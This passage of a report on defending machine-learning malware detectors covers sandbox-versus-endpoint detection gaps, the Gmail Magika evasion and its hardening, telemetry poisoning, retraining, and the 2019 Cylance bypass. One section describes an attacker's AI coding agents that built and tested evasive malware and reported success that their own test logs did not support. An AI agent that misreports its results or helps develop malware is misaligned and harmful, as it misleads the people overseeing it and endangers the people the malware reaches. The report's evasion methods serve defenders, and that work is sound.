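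They tested three published designs for neural networks that classify such records. These are the approximate detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%, for the best design where the results differed:

| Training data | Test data | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox records | Sandbox records of ordinary malware | 95% |
| Sandbox records | Sandbox records, with the mix of programs adjusted to resemble what static layers leave undecided | 60% |
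| Sandbox records | Records from customers' machines | 17% |
| Records from customers' machines | Records from customers' machines | 49% |

The fall from 95% to 60% shows that the behavioural model's mistakes are not independent of those of the static layers. If they were, the model would detect the leftover malware as often as any other. Programs that are hard to classify from the file also tend to be hard to classify from their behaviour. Many of them belong to no known family, for example, and the networks did much worse on such malware even in a sandbox.

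The rest of the fall comes from the difference between a sandbox and a real computer. A sandbox runs every program in the same artificial environment, so related malware leaves very similar records. Even the same program behaves differently from one customer's machine to the next. A network can also come to depend on one sandbox's peculiarities. Moving from the Chinese sandbox to the American one reduced one network's detection rate from 95.0% to 60.7%.

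Malware that recognises a sandbox also distorts the training data. It stops early and leaves a very short record, so the network learns that short records are a sign of malware. This pattern works well in later sandbox tests but not on customers' machines, where the malware keeps running.

Assuming that two models make independent mistakes could greatly understate how much malware gets past both. Suppose a product combines a static model that detects 60% of malware, as Kaspersky's experimental network did, with a behavioural model that detects 95% in sandbox tests. If their mistakes were independent, 2% of malware would get past both (0.4 × 0.05). If the behavioural model detected only 49% of what the static model missed, 20% would get past both (0.4 × 0.51), and if it detected only 17%, the figure would rise to 33% (0.4 × 0.83). The inputs come from different studies with different false-positive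 rates, so these results illustrate how large the error could be and don't estimate any product's miss rate.

Kaya and colleagues improved the networks slightly by training them to give the same answer for different records of the same program and by allowing for uncertain labels or the mix of programs. Detection on customers' machines rose from 17% to 22% for networks trained on sandbox records, and from 49% to 52% for those trained on customers' records.

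A vendor may do better than this because it can collect records from millions of customers, while the researchers had only about 500 malicious programs from customers' machines for training and 400 for testing. Their networks were also research designs, not the vendor's own behavioural model.

Other features of the study make its results look too good. The researchers picked the best versions of their networks using the test data, and they allowed a false-positive rate of 1%. The records also ran until each program ended, so a detection could come after the damage was done. A real monitor has to detect malware while the program is still running, with less evidence.

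The findings also cast doubt on vendors' sandbox results. Chistyakov and colleagues trained and tested Kaspersky's monotonic behavioural models on sandbox logs, and the best had an AUC of 0.994. In Kaya and colleagues' study, the AUC of sandbox-trained networks fell from 0.990 on sandbox records to 0.784 on customers' machines. The AUC of Kaspersky's model may fall less, but a buyer who wants to rely on such a layer should ask for results from real machines, on programs that the earlier layers missed.

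### When one model controls the other layers

The arithmetic above assumes that every layer examines the file, but an early layer often decides whether a later one runs, so a mistake in the early layer can stop an effective later one from running. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found this weakness in Gmail. The researchers, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, had the Gmail team's permission to attack the live service.

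Gmail scans attachments in three stages. Signatures catch known malware. If they find nothing, Magika and some older tools identify the type of file, and Gmail sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. Running every advanced scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive. Google says that Magika's greater accuracy lets Gmail send 11% more files to its specialised document scanners. But if Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF scanner may never examine it.

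Magika is open source, and Gmail used the same model as the public version, so the researchers had white-box access. Magika also reads only 1,536 bytes of each file. The researchers made it misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats by changing just 13 bytes, while keeping the files valid. With more changes, they succeeded every time.

These rates measure how often the type of file was misidentified, not how often malware got past Gmail. The researchers report a single demonstration against the whole system, in which a malicious PDF reached another of their accounts. The other layers made the attack harder, because the researchers also had to get past signatures and rules based on file extensions, but they didn't have to defeat the PDF scanner.

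The team kept Gmail's model private and looked for a version that would resist attacks developed on surrogate models that imitate it. Retraining the same design from a different random starting point helped at first. An attack that changed ten bytes and was developed on one surrogate succeeded 35% of the time, but training more surrogates brought the success rate back up. Different network designs and different choices of bytes also made the attack harder, but not hard enough to stop an attacker with plenty of computing power.

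Adversarial training protected only against changes about as large as those used in training. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training changes covered ten bytes, and to below 90% when they covered 15. The researchers rejected the method because they considered even small losses in accuracy unacceptable for a service of Gmail's size.

The version they deployed scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. Without the key, an attacker can't easily build a surrogate model that responds to changes in a file as the deployed model does. The scrambling uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies many rounds, because further rounds made the model much less accurate. It adds less than a microsecond per file.

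| Version of Magika | What the attacker had | Bytes changed | Files misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, in Gmail | The model itself | 13 | 90% |
| Retrained from a new starting point | One surrogate | 10 | 35% |
| With secret scrambling, now in Gmail | 512 surrogates trained with other keys | 50 | 20% |

The 90% and 20% figures aren't directly comparable, because the attacker in the first row had the model and the attacker in the last row did not. The retrained model is a better baseline, since attacks on it using many surrogates succeeded almost as often as a direct attack, while attacks using 512 surrogates achieved little against the scrambled version. An attacker who obtained both the key and the model could still evade the scrambled version, as could one able to make very many attempts or very large changes.

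Gmail had several other layers of defence, but Google also hardened the weak model. That model's protection depends largely on secrecy, much as a cloud model's does.

Endpoint products also make early decisions about which files to analyse further. Kaspersky's two-stage scan can clear a file at the first stage, and Defender's client decides which files to refer to the cloud. If a product judges a file harmless at such a point, it can skip the later static checks, although behaviour monitoring may still catch the program when it runs. Anyone assessing a product should therefore ask which early verdicts stop further analysis, and test the models that produce them as if no later layer existed.

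## Watching for tampering and retraining quickly

Hardening a model, as Google did with Magika in Gmail, makes it more difficult to evade, but an attacker with enough attempts may still succeed. Vendors therefore also retrain their models regularly and watch for signs that someone is testing or misleading them. These measures work only if the vendor notices the attack in time and can trust its training data.

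### From telemetry to a new model

Telemetry is the data that installed products send back to the vendor, such as descriptions of files, verdicts and records of what programs did. Vendors use it in a repeating cycle:

1. Collect telemetry and sample files from customers' machines.
2. Look for anomalies, such as a sudden rise in files that no model can classify.
3. Label the new files as malicious or harmless.
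4. Retrain the model.
5. Test the new model, especially for false positives.
6. Release it, monitor its results and start again.

CrowdStrike's *From Data to Deployment* (2022) describes much the same cycle. Automated systems label incoming files. Another process continuously searches the training data for conflicting labels, and human experts review what it finds. Once a model is in use, data scientists and analysts look for its false positives and add them to the next round of training data. CrowdStrike says this keeps its labels as accurate as possible, but it doesn't publish an error rate.

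In 2018, Parikh and colleagues recommended that vendors check incoming telemetry for outliers before training, so that manipulated data doesn't reach the model. After release, they recommended tracking the number of files, the distribution of the data and the number of blocks, and setting up alerts for possible tampering. If a model suddenly blocks fewer files, attackers may have found a way past it, or a large campaign may have ended, so an unusual number doesn't prove an attack.

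Harmless software can also look anomalous. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* reports that AI coding agents, which write and run software for a developer, set off rules in the company's endpoint product that were meant to detect attackers. As more customers use these agents, real attacks will probably become harder to pick out.

Labelling is slow for files that automated systems can't classify, because an expert may have to take the program apart. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* presents a prototype AI agent that does this work without information about where the file came from. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Debuts AI Agent Able to Reverse Engineer Malware*, the agent found 83% of the malicious files in public collections of Windows drivers, and 98% of the files it called malicious really were. Microsoft also tested the agent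 on about 4,000 files that the company's automated systems had failed to classify. This test is closer to what a vendor needs, but the 83% and 98% figures don't apply to it.

### How quickly a vendor can respond

Vendors have published times for several steps. The times below come from Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017), CrowdStrike, and an undated comment by Sophos researcher Chester Wisniewski in *Reality of AI in cybersecurity*.

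| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First cloud verdict on a suspicious file | 312 milliseconds | Microsoft |
| Upload of the file | About 2 seconds | Microsoft |
| Update of an existing model with new malware only | About an hour | Wisniewski |
| Full retraining | One day | CrowdStrike |
| Full retraining | About a week | Wisniewski |

Microsoft's times are for a single file, which Defender kept locked in the meantime. By default, Defender waited up to 10 seconds after the upload for the cloud's answer. CrowdStrike's figure of one day covers only training. Its data scientists then spend about an hour evaluating the model. The company doesn't say how long labelling and release take, or how often it releases a model.

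A response that takes even a day is too slow to stop many campaigns. In the Emotet campaign of February 2018, Defender's existing models blocked attacks on more than a thousand targets in half an hour. Microsoft described a much smaller campaign that September, which aimed to steal information from just under 200 targets. The attackers emailed documents disguised as statements from local businesses, mostly to people in the same area. Four cloud models classified the documents as malicious at the start of the campaign. One was a simple linear model for files other than Windows programs, which relied most on similarity hashes and on properties that Microsoft's experts had defined.

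With so few targets, the campaign could have been over before Microsoft could collect the documents, label them and train a new model. Retraining mainly helps against the next campaign. To stop the current one, a vendor needs models that already detect the new malware, or a response that doesn't involve training. When Defender blocked Bad Rabbit, for example, the cloud service only had to run the file in a sandbox and block its hash.

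The model's location also affects how soon a retrained version takes effect. A new cloud model takes effect the next time a device sends a query. A model on the device stays in use until the device installs an update, which may take much longer on a machine that is rarely online. An attacker can keep a copy of the old on-device model and compare it with the new one to see what changed.

A connected product can make up for some of this delay. If CrowdStrike's cloud model detects a file that the model on the device missed, it instructs the device to quarantine the file or block the process. This lets CrowdStrike correct some of the device model's mistakes before releasing a new version, but only for customers who are online.

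### Decay and forgetting

Malware detection models get worse with age. Wisniewski explains that a model can recognise malware it has never processed if the malware is similar enough to its training data. New malware gradually becomes less similar, so the model misses more of it until the vendor updates the model. A Sophos chart shows consistently high detection rates for files from the training period and lower rates for later files.

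One way to update a model is to keep every sample and retrain on all of them. Wisniewski says this gives the best detection, but the data keeps growing and each update takes longer. The other way is fine-tuning, where the vendor keeps training the existing model on new samples only. This is the one-hour update in the table. Its drawback is catastrophic forgetting, which means the model may stop recognising older malware as it adjusts to new malware. This matters because criminals reuse old code, and some old malware returns after years.

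Hillary Sanders, a researcher at Sophos, compared three ways to reduce forgetting:

- Data rehearsal mixes a small selection of old samples with the new ones.
- A lower learning rate limits how much each new sample can change the model. If the rate is too low, the model takes too long to learn new malware.
- Elastic weight consolidation, which builds on 2017 work by Google's DeepMind, pulls the model back towards its earlier version when it starts to forget.

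The third method adds a penalty to the training error. In its standard form, training minimises

error on new samples + λ · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ is one of the model's weights, θᵢ* is its value before the update, Fᵢ measures how important that weight was for the old samples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights that mattered little for old malware can change freely, while changes to important ones are costly.

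Sophos considered data rehearsal the best compromise because it is simple, preserves detection of old malware, and allows much faster updates than full retraining. With all three methods, the models detected older malware better than malware that appeared after the training period, so frequent updates reduce the decline in detection but don't prevent it.

An attacker could also exploit forgetting by reusing malware that the model detects less reliably after a recent update. A signature for that malware would still work, so a vendor that frequently fine-tunes its models has an extra reason to keep its old signatures.

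### Fake traffic for a digital certificate

Attackers can also target the data a vendor learns from. Parikh and colleagues described attackers who sent Defender fake traffic to build up a good reputation for a digital certificate quickly. If a certificate appears on many files that all seem harmless, a system that learns from telemetry may begin to trust it. Malware signed with the same certificate could then get a lower score. The attackers had guessed some of the main features Microsoft used: time, amount of traffic and the certificate itself.

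The attack targeted Windows 8. Microsoft first noticed it because an unusually high percentage of traffic went unclassified. The slides chart the classified percentage separately for Windows 7, 8 and 10, which makes a problem affecting only one version easier to spot.

While investigating, Microsoft also found low-volume attacks and attacks that used unsigned files. It might not have found these so soon without the larger attack, because a few fake files hardly change an overall percentage. A careful attacker could build a reputation slowly and stay below the alert threshold.

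Microsoft's team responded by building complementary models that used additional features to separate the fake traffic from real telemetry. Together, the models removed the attack traffic from the training data. If Microsoft had retrained its existing models on everything that arrived, they might have learned to treat the certificate as trustworthy.

Parikh and colleagues don't say which features the new models used, presumably to avoid helping attackers. They also don't say how much fake traffic had already entered the training data, or whether any malware got through because of it. The case shows that attackers were willing to manipulate a vendor's telemetry and that the vendor could detect at least some attempts, but not how often such attempts succeed.

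Microsoft's practice of keeping a constant ratio of malicious to harmless files in the training data (a fixed label distribution) also gives some protection. Suppose a vendor normally trains on 1 million malicious and 1 million harmless files, and an attacker adds 3 million fake harmless ones. Without a fixed ratio, the model would train on four harmless files for each malicious one and might label more files harmless. A fixed ratio prevents this shift. But if the vendor picks its 1 million harmless files at random from the 4 million available, about 750,000 will be fake, so it still has to filter out the fakes before training.

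### How retraining can spread a mistake

Attackers can poison a model by planting misleading data, but a vendor can also poison its own model by accident. If a modified malicious file evades the current detector and nobody reports a problem, an automated system may label the file as harmless. The next model trains on that label and learns that similar files are harmless, so the evasion works better after the update. The faster a vendor retrains, the less time it has to find such mistakes.

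The 2026 study *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* simulated this problem with modified malware it had created. The researchers assumed that an independent detector labels new files for training and that some modified malware fools it. They added modified files to the training data of a decision-tree ensemble and labelled some or all of them as harmless. They tried 11 proportions of wrong labels and 9 amounts of added data, training 99 models for each of their two collections. For each file they added, they removed an ordinary file with the opposite label to keep the classes balanced.

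In the collection sorted by malware family, 26.1% of the modified malware in the test set evaded the model before poisoning. The evasion rate rose to 92.8% when modified files with wrong labels made up 0.5% of the training data, which would be 500 files in a training set of 100,000.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because the model's F1 score on unmodified files was 0.996 both before and after this amount of poisoning. A vendor that tests a new model only on ordinary malware and harmless software could unknowingly release the poisoned version. To find the problem, it would have to test every new model on a separate set of modified malware with reliable labels.

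The same modified files improved the model if enough of them were labeled correctly. In the family collection, adding them generally lowered the evasion rate when at most 10% had the wrong label and raised it when 20% or more did. In the collection sorted by malware type, evasion still fell with 20% wrong labels, and in some cases with 30%. Adversarial data augmentation can therefore backfire if a vendor collects modified malware from outside sources and mislabels much of it. Copies that the vendor makes from known malware are less likely to be mislabeled.

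The jump from 26.1% to 92.8% probably overstates the effect on a commercial model. The researchers suspect that the family collection's low diversity made the original model look too good. That model detected only 27.5% of the malware in the other collection. In the more varied collection, 72.9% of modified malware evaded the model even before poisoning, so the evasion rate had much less room to rise. The same attack tools also produced both the poisoned training files and the modified test files, so the two were more alike than a vendor might find in practice.

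The study also tested a single static model, without a product's other layers. But if a vendor trains several models on the same wrong labels, they may all learn the same mistake.

### Finding attackers while they test

A vendor would have more time to react if it could identify malware authors before they release anything. Microsoft data scientists Sanghvi and Blackbird proposed a way to do this in *Starving malware authors through dynamic classification*, presented at the Virus Bulletin conference in October 2018. They reasoned that as cloud protection improved, malware authors might have to test against it, and their devices would then appear in Defender's telemetry.

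They planned to start with a sample of devices that probably belonged to malware authors, chosen using telemetry patterns, device information and suspicious files that originated on the devices. A classifier would then learn what these devices had in common and look for others like them. Microsoft could block files from such devices even if no model had classified the files as malicious.

Blocking everything would warn the malware writers, who could switch to another device. Sanghvi and Blackbird therefore wanted to find out how many files Microsoft could block before the malware writers disappeared and Microsoft had to find them again. This means leaving some suspicious files unblocked, which could put customers at risk if the malware writers released them. The classifier could also mistake a software developer or security researcher for a malware writer, since they also create new programs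 and run them repeatedly. The conference abstract describes the plan and a test of it with experimental cloud protection, but gives no results.

### Attackers who test with AI agents

In May 2026, Sophos found an attacker using AI agents to develop and test malware against endpoint products. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) calls the operator STAC6994 and says about a dozen agents worked through Cursor, a commercial coding tool. Some wrote and tested malware, while others set up virtual machines or kept documentation. The agents also read security researchers' articles and turned the techniques in them into tests. The operation produced nearly 80 modules that tried more than 70 evasion techniques. Sophos later linked the operator to ransomware attacks and data theft.

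Sophos' descriptions of the tested products differ slightly. The report's opening letter lists Sophos, CrowdStrike and Windows Defender, each on its own virtual machine. The case study in the same report lists one machine with Sophos, one with CrowdStrike and one without any EDR, for comparison. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* names all three products as targets but describes the same machines as the case study does. The test machines ran Windows Server 2022, which normally includes Defender Antivirus, so the comparison machine may also have served as the Defender test, though Sophos doesn't say so.

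The success rate is also uncertain. The agents first reported that most attempts failed. After several rounds of changes, they reported that the modules evaded the products almost every time. Sophos' analysts found that the documented test results didn't necessarily support this, and they couldn't explain the discrepancy. The agents may have misread their own results, so their claims are poor evidence of how weak the products were.

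Sophos is more confident in its finding about speed. It says the agents cut a development and testing cycle from weeks to days, although people still reviewed the results and directed the work. Faster development by attackers reduces the benefit of regular retraining. If a vendor replaces its model every week, an attacker who needs three weeks to prepare will see it change about three times, and an evasion that worked early on may fail by the end. An attacker who needs three days may face the same model throughout. But many EDR detections are behavioural rules, so retraining is only part of the response. The protections Sophos listed for this case are named detections for particular tools, and it doesn't mention a retrained model.

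Attackers can also train an AI model specifically to evade detection. Avery announced such a model from the security company Outflank in *Training Specialist Models* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* (2025) relayed a report that the model's malware fully evaded Defender for Endpoint about 8% of the time.

### What offline testing hides

Sophos discovered STAC6994 because one of the attacker's test machines was connected to a customer's Sophos account and set off alerts. The malicious files were in a folder named "test". Sophos doesn't say how the attacker got access to the account, but SentinelOne's report on attacks against the company describes a market in stolen access of this kind. The discovery supports the idea that a connected product can expose attackers who test against it, but it is a single case, and nobody knows how many others test without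 being noticed. Sophos calls the case unusual because the attacker left the whole development system on a device that its analysts could examine.

The attacker could have tried to avoid discovery by disconnecting the test machine from the internet, but the results would then have been less reliable. One product in Song and colleagues' experiment caught the modified ransomware only when the product was online, so an attacker who had tested only offline would have expected every file to evade detection.

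An attacker who works on malware offline and connects only for a final check gets a reliable result while giving the vendor only a few queries to notice. A product that detects malware as well offline as online, as Bitdefender's did in AV-Comparatives' file scans, protects disconnected customers better, but it also gives attackers more reliable results from tests the vendor can't see. The vendor may then learn of the malware only when it reaches a customer.

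## Repairing a published bypass: the Cylance case of 2019

In July 2019, a security firm published a way to bypass the model in CylancePROTECT, an endpoint product from BlackBerry Cylance, after studying the model on its own machines. The vendor had to repair the model in public. CylancePROTECT relied heavily on a neural network on the customer's device, a design the company had promoted. Cylance's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution in Cybersecurity* (2018) criticised layered products for the resources they use and cloud-based ones for leaving disconnected machines unprotected.

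### What Skylight found

Skylight Cyber, a Sydney firm, published *Cylance, I Kill You!* on 18 July 2019. Its researchers, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, had added text from one computer game to known malware, and Cylance's product then classified most of it as harmless. This worked for all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and for 340 of a larger set of 384 files (88.54%). SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives a rate of over 83% for the larger set, probably from a run before Skylight refined the method.

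The bypass used benign-content addition. The product extracted about 7,000 features from each Windows program, and the network converted them into a score between −1000 (most malicious) and +1000 (most harmless). Many of the features depended on the text in the file, and the network had learned to treat some text as very strong evidence that a file was harmless. Adding such text to one password-stealing tool raised its score from −852 to +999 without changing its malicious part.

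The product also had a list of exceptions, which could override the network's score for files that closely resembled certain known programs. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware* attributes the bias to this kind of whitelisting, but according to Skylight, the added text changed the main network's score. The researchers considered it impractical to imitate a file on the list, because that would have meant matching thousands of features. The difference affects the repair, because a vendor can delete a bad exception in minutes, but correcting a bias in a network usually means changing its features or retraining it.

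Skylight hadn't warned the vendor before releasing the bypass. In SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Ashkenazy said that he and Zini didn't regard the finding as a software vulnerability. Loeb (2019) called the release irresponsible in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. Skylight did withhold the name of the game and the text until September, which gave the vendor some time.

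### The dispute over "universal"

BlackBerry Cylance (2019) quickly confirmed a problem and promised an automatic fix within days. On 21 July, it disputed Skylight's description of the bypass as universal. It said the technique allowed attackers to bypass "one of the anti-malware components" in certain circumstances.

Skylight's figures partly support Cylance, since 44 of the 384 files didn't get through. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), published by CERT/CC, the center at Carnegie Mellon University that analyses and publicises software flaws, reports that the bypass worked only 50% of the time in Cylance's internal tests. An attacker with ten malicious programs needs only one that works, and CERT/CC pointed out that this would take little effort at either rate.

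"Universal" can also mean that a file evading the model on one machine will evade it on all of them. The former Cylance employees who led the repair later founded HiddenLayer, which describes the bypass as producing files that could "infect every Cylance customer". HiddenLayer sells protection for AI models, so it benefits from making the incident sound serious, but the point holds for any product that ships the same model to everyone.

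### The three parts of the fix

BlackBerry Cylance described each part of its fix in a single sentence, so the details are partly a matter of inference.

The first part of the fix added checks for tampering to the parser, the program that reads a file and extracts its features. If the parser detects manipulated features, it prevents them from affecting the score. For example, it could ignore text in places where a working program wouldn't need it. The network stays the same, so a vendor can make this change quickly. But the parser can only discard the manipulation it detects, and an attacker may find a more natural-looking way to add the text.

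The second part changed the model to detect when some features became "proportionally overweight", meaning that they influenced the result too much compared with the rest. One way to prevent this is to limit how much a group of features can contribute. In an invented logistic model, a file's malicious features add 4 to the total and the attacker's text subtracts 6, so the score falls from σ(4) = 0.98 to σ(−2) = 0.12. If the model limits the effect of text to −2, the score falls only to σ(2) = 0.88, and the product still blocks the file at a threshold of 0.8.

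This limit doesn't protect malware detections close to the threshold. If the malicious features add only 1.5, the score is 0.82 without the added text and σ(−0.5) = 0.38 with it, even with the limit in place. The model could instead count the imbalance as a sign of malware, but then it might flag harmless programs that contain a lot of text.

The third part removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. For those features, this is the most thorough of the three parts, because changing them can no longer affect the model's output. But those features also helped the model recognise ordinary files. BlackBerry Cylance didn't say how many features it removed, or how the change affected detection and false positives. It could instead have kept the features and put them under monotonic constraints.

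Ashkenazy had predicted that the vendor could quickly block the particular text he had used, but attackers would easily get around such a block. He said that correcting the bias would require different features, much less dependence on text, retraining and careful validation. The announced fix did more than block that text, but three days is very little time for the rest of that work. In a 2025 interview with ReversingLabs, Malcolm Harkins said that the repair team had "spent months" on the problem. Harkins had been Cylance's chief security and trust officer until shortly before the bypass and now works for HiddenLayer. If he is right, the July fix was probably only the first stage.

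### Cloud first, devices later

By 21 July, BlackBerry Cylance had corrected the scoring in its cloud service. Customers' devices needed a new version of the agent, the software that runs the model locally. The company planned to send out this version over the next few days. On 2 August, *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, referred users to CERT/CC and the vendor for the patch.

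Connected devices got the update automatically. Disconnected machines would have kept the flawed model longest, although the company had considered its design especially good at protecting them.

The repair also didn't reach every edition at the same time. In a statement dated 31 July and published by CERT/CC, Cylance said it had fully fixed the vulnerability. On 7 September, Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition, Cylance SmartAV. Cylance had told Skylight that the business edition, CylancePROTECT, was fixed, but Skylight couldn't check this. If the two editions share a model, an attacker who buys the home edition might learn a lot about the business edition, so a vendor has good reason to repair both together.

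### The SE Labs retest

BlackBerry Cylance then asked SE Labs, a British testing company, to check the repaired CylancePROTECT, and announced the result in September 2019. According to BlackBerry Cylance, SE Labs modified several types of common and damaging malware, using Skylight's techniques and others that attackers might find attractive. The product's machine-learning features detected every variation.

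The SE Labs result is better evidence than the vendor's own assurance, and it concerns the machine-learning part specifically, so other layers presumably didn't produce it. BlackBerry Cylance's announcement omits the number of files, the list of modifications and the false-positive rate. A perfect result is hard to interpret without the number of files. If SE Labs tested 30 independent files and the product detected all of them, the true evasion rate could still be as high as about 10%. With 300 files, the limit would be about 1%.

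The missing false-positive rate matters just as much, because a product could pass the test by flagging every file with added text, including harmless installers. It is also unclear whether SE Labs studied the repaired model before choosing its modifications, the way Skylight studied the original. If it didn't, the test was easier to pass than a new attack on the repaired model would be to block.

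SE Labs' *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018) gives considerably more detail about an earlier test of the same product. The testers used a model from May 2015, blocked all updates and exposed it to threats that appeared later. This measured how well an old model recognises new malware. Nobody had modified the malware to evade the model, so the test couldn't have revealed the weakness that Skylight found.

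### CERT/CC's judgement

In CERT/CC's note of 1 August, Jonathan Spring and Allen Householder were more cautious than the vendor. They expected the patch to stop the text Skylight had used and to make similar bypasses harder to find. But they considered the flaw an example of a common weakness in machine learning and didn't expect an easy solution. They wrote that the features left in the model "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering".

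They based this on the similarity between Cylance's network and image-recognition networks that researchers had fooled. They acknowledged that they knew of no public evidence on whether a file's structure makes tampering harder. Kaspersky's 2021 experiment supported them, because changing only the section statistics fooled its network nearly as often as changing only the text.

SE Labs' result is consistent with CERT/CC's judgement, because a repaired model can detect every file in a test and still be vulnerable to an attacker who starts again with the new version.

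CERT/CC advised developers to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and to test their models with the public toolkits that researchers use to generate attacks. It advised customers to add another check outside the device, such as a scan on the mail server or web proxy.

### A weak model or too few layers

Cylance treated the problem as a weakness in the model, and all three parts of its fix concerned the parser, the features or the network. Skylight instead recommended a hybrid product that uses machine learning mainly for unknown files and verifies the results with older methods. Loeb understood Skylight to mean that the real failure was the lack of signatures or other rules to double-check the model.

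In Mello's *When machine learning is hacked*, the analyst Fernando Montenegro warns against depending on a single model, and Hyrum Anderson of Endgame, one of the researchers behind that company's 2018 attack experiment, argues for using signatures and machine learning together. Ashkenazy thought that products from Symantec and Trend Micro were safe from this kind of bypass because they relied less on AI, but he hadn't tested them.

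BlackBerry Cylance replied that machine learning wasn't its only defence. CylancePROTECT also had memory defence and controls on scripts and devices, and the company sold a separate EDR product. But when Skylight ran modified malware on virtual machines with Cylance's software installed, whichever protections were active failed to stop it.

Both explanations are partly right. Skylight's test files were known malware with the malicious part intact, so a signature for that part could have detected many of them whatever the model's score. But a product without effective behaviour monitoring would still depend on the model to detect new malware.

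Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give the strongest argument for repairing the model. They argue that most organisations can manage without robust models, but consider them "one of the only viable options" in the Cylance case because antivirus companies sell to home users, so anyone can obtain the product and reverse-engineer the model. Measures such as restricting who can query the model don't help when the attacker already has a copy.

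They describe the attack differently from Skylight, saying that the added content came from the product's whitelist. This doesn't affect the argument about access. A more serious objection, which they note in their own paper, is that malware authors can evade antivirus products more easily by packing their files. Even a model that resisted added text perfectly would still need unpacking or behavioural detection alongside it.

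### The order of work for a vendor

Software companies have an established routine for handling vulnerabilities, but it fits machine-learning models poorly. CERT/CC's note on Cylance lists no CVE identifier, the standard reference number for a software vulnerability. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021) examined what would change if flaws in machine learning received these identifiers, and found no clear line of communication between the researchers who study such flaws and the people who run the affected systems. A vendor can start by giving researchers a contact for reporting model bypasses and stating that it treats them as vulnerabilities.

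Once a report arrives, the Cylance case suggests this order:

1. Reproduce the bypass and measure its success rate on a large set of malware, including files the researchers didn't use.
2. Find out which component failed and which features changed the score. An exception list, a parser and a network need different repairs.
3. Correct the cloud model and add temporary rules or signatures, since these reach connected customers first.
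4. Change the features or retrain the device model, then check detection and false positives on ordinary files at the threshold the product uses.
5. Release the update for every edition that contains the flawed model, and track how many devices have installed it.
6. Have someone attack the repaired model from scratch, with full access to it, and publish the number of files, the modifications and the false positives.
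7. Run the evasive files on protected machines to find out why no other layer stopped them.

The last step can begin on the first day because it doesn't depend on the new model. It may also provide the quickest protection if a behavioural rule turns out to be missing or switched off.

### The product since 2019

BlackBerry kept developing the model, which was in its sixth generation at the time of the bypass. BlackBerry's undated web page *What Is AI for Cybersecurity?* describes a seventh. Harkins says that the incident damaged customers' trust and lost the company some renewals, but gives no figures.

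BlackBerry had bought Cylance for $1.4 billion. SC Media's *Cylance offloaded to Arctic Wolf for $160M* reports that BlackBerry sold it six years later for $160 million to Arctic Wolf, a security operations company. SecurityBrief's *Arctic Wolf completes acquisition of Blackberry's Cylance* (2025) reports that the sale closed in February 2025. Much else could have reduced Cylance's value in that time, so the difference doesn't measure the bypass's effect on the price.

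Cylance's technology, once sold on the strength of its model, is now part of Aurora Endpoint Security, which was still on sale in August 2026. Arctic Wolf (2026) promotes the product together with a security operations service that offers human monitoring and draws on more than 1,000 practitioners.

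## Checking a vendor's claim of robustness

BlackBerry Cylance announced a perfect result for its repaired model without giving the number of files or the false-positive rate. Most vendors' claims about hardening leave similar gaps, and seven questions usually reveal them:

1. Did the vendor measure the model in production or in research? A research model may be unusable in a product. Ponte and colleagues point out that some detectors are very accurate but need seconds or minutes to reach a verdict.
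2. Did it use its own files or a public collection? A vendor's own files are closer to what its customers have, but outsiders can't repeat the test.
3. What was the false-positive rate? Detection at 1% says little about detection at the 0.001% a product may need.
4. Were the changes to the malware random, or did the attacker adapt them to the model? Adapting doesn't require gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes an attacker who tries random changes, keeps the best one and continues from there.
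5. Did the test cover the model alone or the whole product?
6. Who did the measuring, and who paid for it?
7. When? A result applies only to the version tested, and vendors replace their models often.

The table applies these questions to the measures that vendors have described.

| Vendor and measure | Evidence | Setting and data | False-positive rate | Changes to malware | What the test covered | Measured by |
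|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: monotonic models | One model uniquely blocked malware on 200,000 devices a month | Production, customers' files | Not given | Whatever attackers used | One model in the product | Microsoft, 2019 |
| Microsoft: stacked ensemble | Detection fell from 96.18% to 95.85% with ten random models added | Vendor's test, own data | About 0.9% | None | Ensemble | Microsoft, 2018 |
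| Kaspersky: monotonic behavioural models | AUC of 0.994 | Research, own sandbox logs | Not given | None (the guarantee is mathematical) | Model | Kaspersky, 2018 |
| Kaspersky: layers around the model | An attack removed 89% of a network's detections | Research, own files | 0.001% | Adaptive, simulated | Model without the layers | Kaspersky, 2021 |
| CrowdStrike: training on modified malware | Detection rose from 80% to 90% | Research, own files | Fixed, but not given | Attacks configured in advance | Model | CrowdStrike, 2023 |
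| BlackBerry Cylance: repaired parser, features and model | All modified malware detected | Finished product in a laboratory | Not given | Skylight's techniques and others | Machine-learning part of the product | SE Labs, for the vendor, 2019 |
| ReversingLabs: random changes in training | Flipped verdicts fell almost to zero | Development, own files | Not given | Random | Model | ReversingLabs, year unclear |
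| Trend Micro: retraining | No result for a retrained model | Research, own files | Not given | Adaptive | Model before retraining | Trend Micro, 2018 |
| Sophos: several layers | No figures | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Sophos, about 2019 |

In the table, only Microsoft's figure for monotonic models comes from customers' machines, only Kaspersky's 2021 experiment used a false-positive rate low enough for a product, and only BlackBerry Cylance had an outside laboratory do the testing. The newest dated figure is from 2023, so customers are unlikely to still be running any of the models measured.

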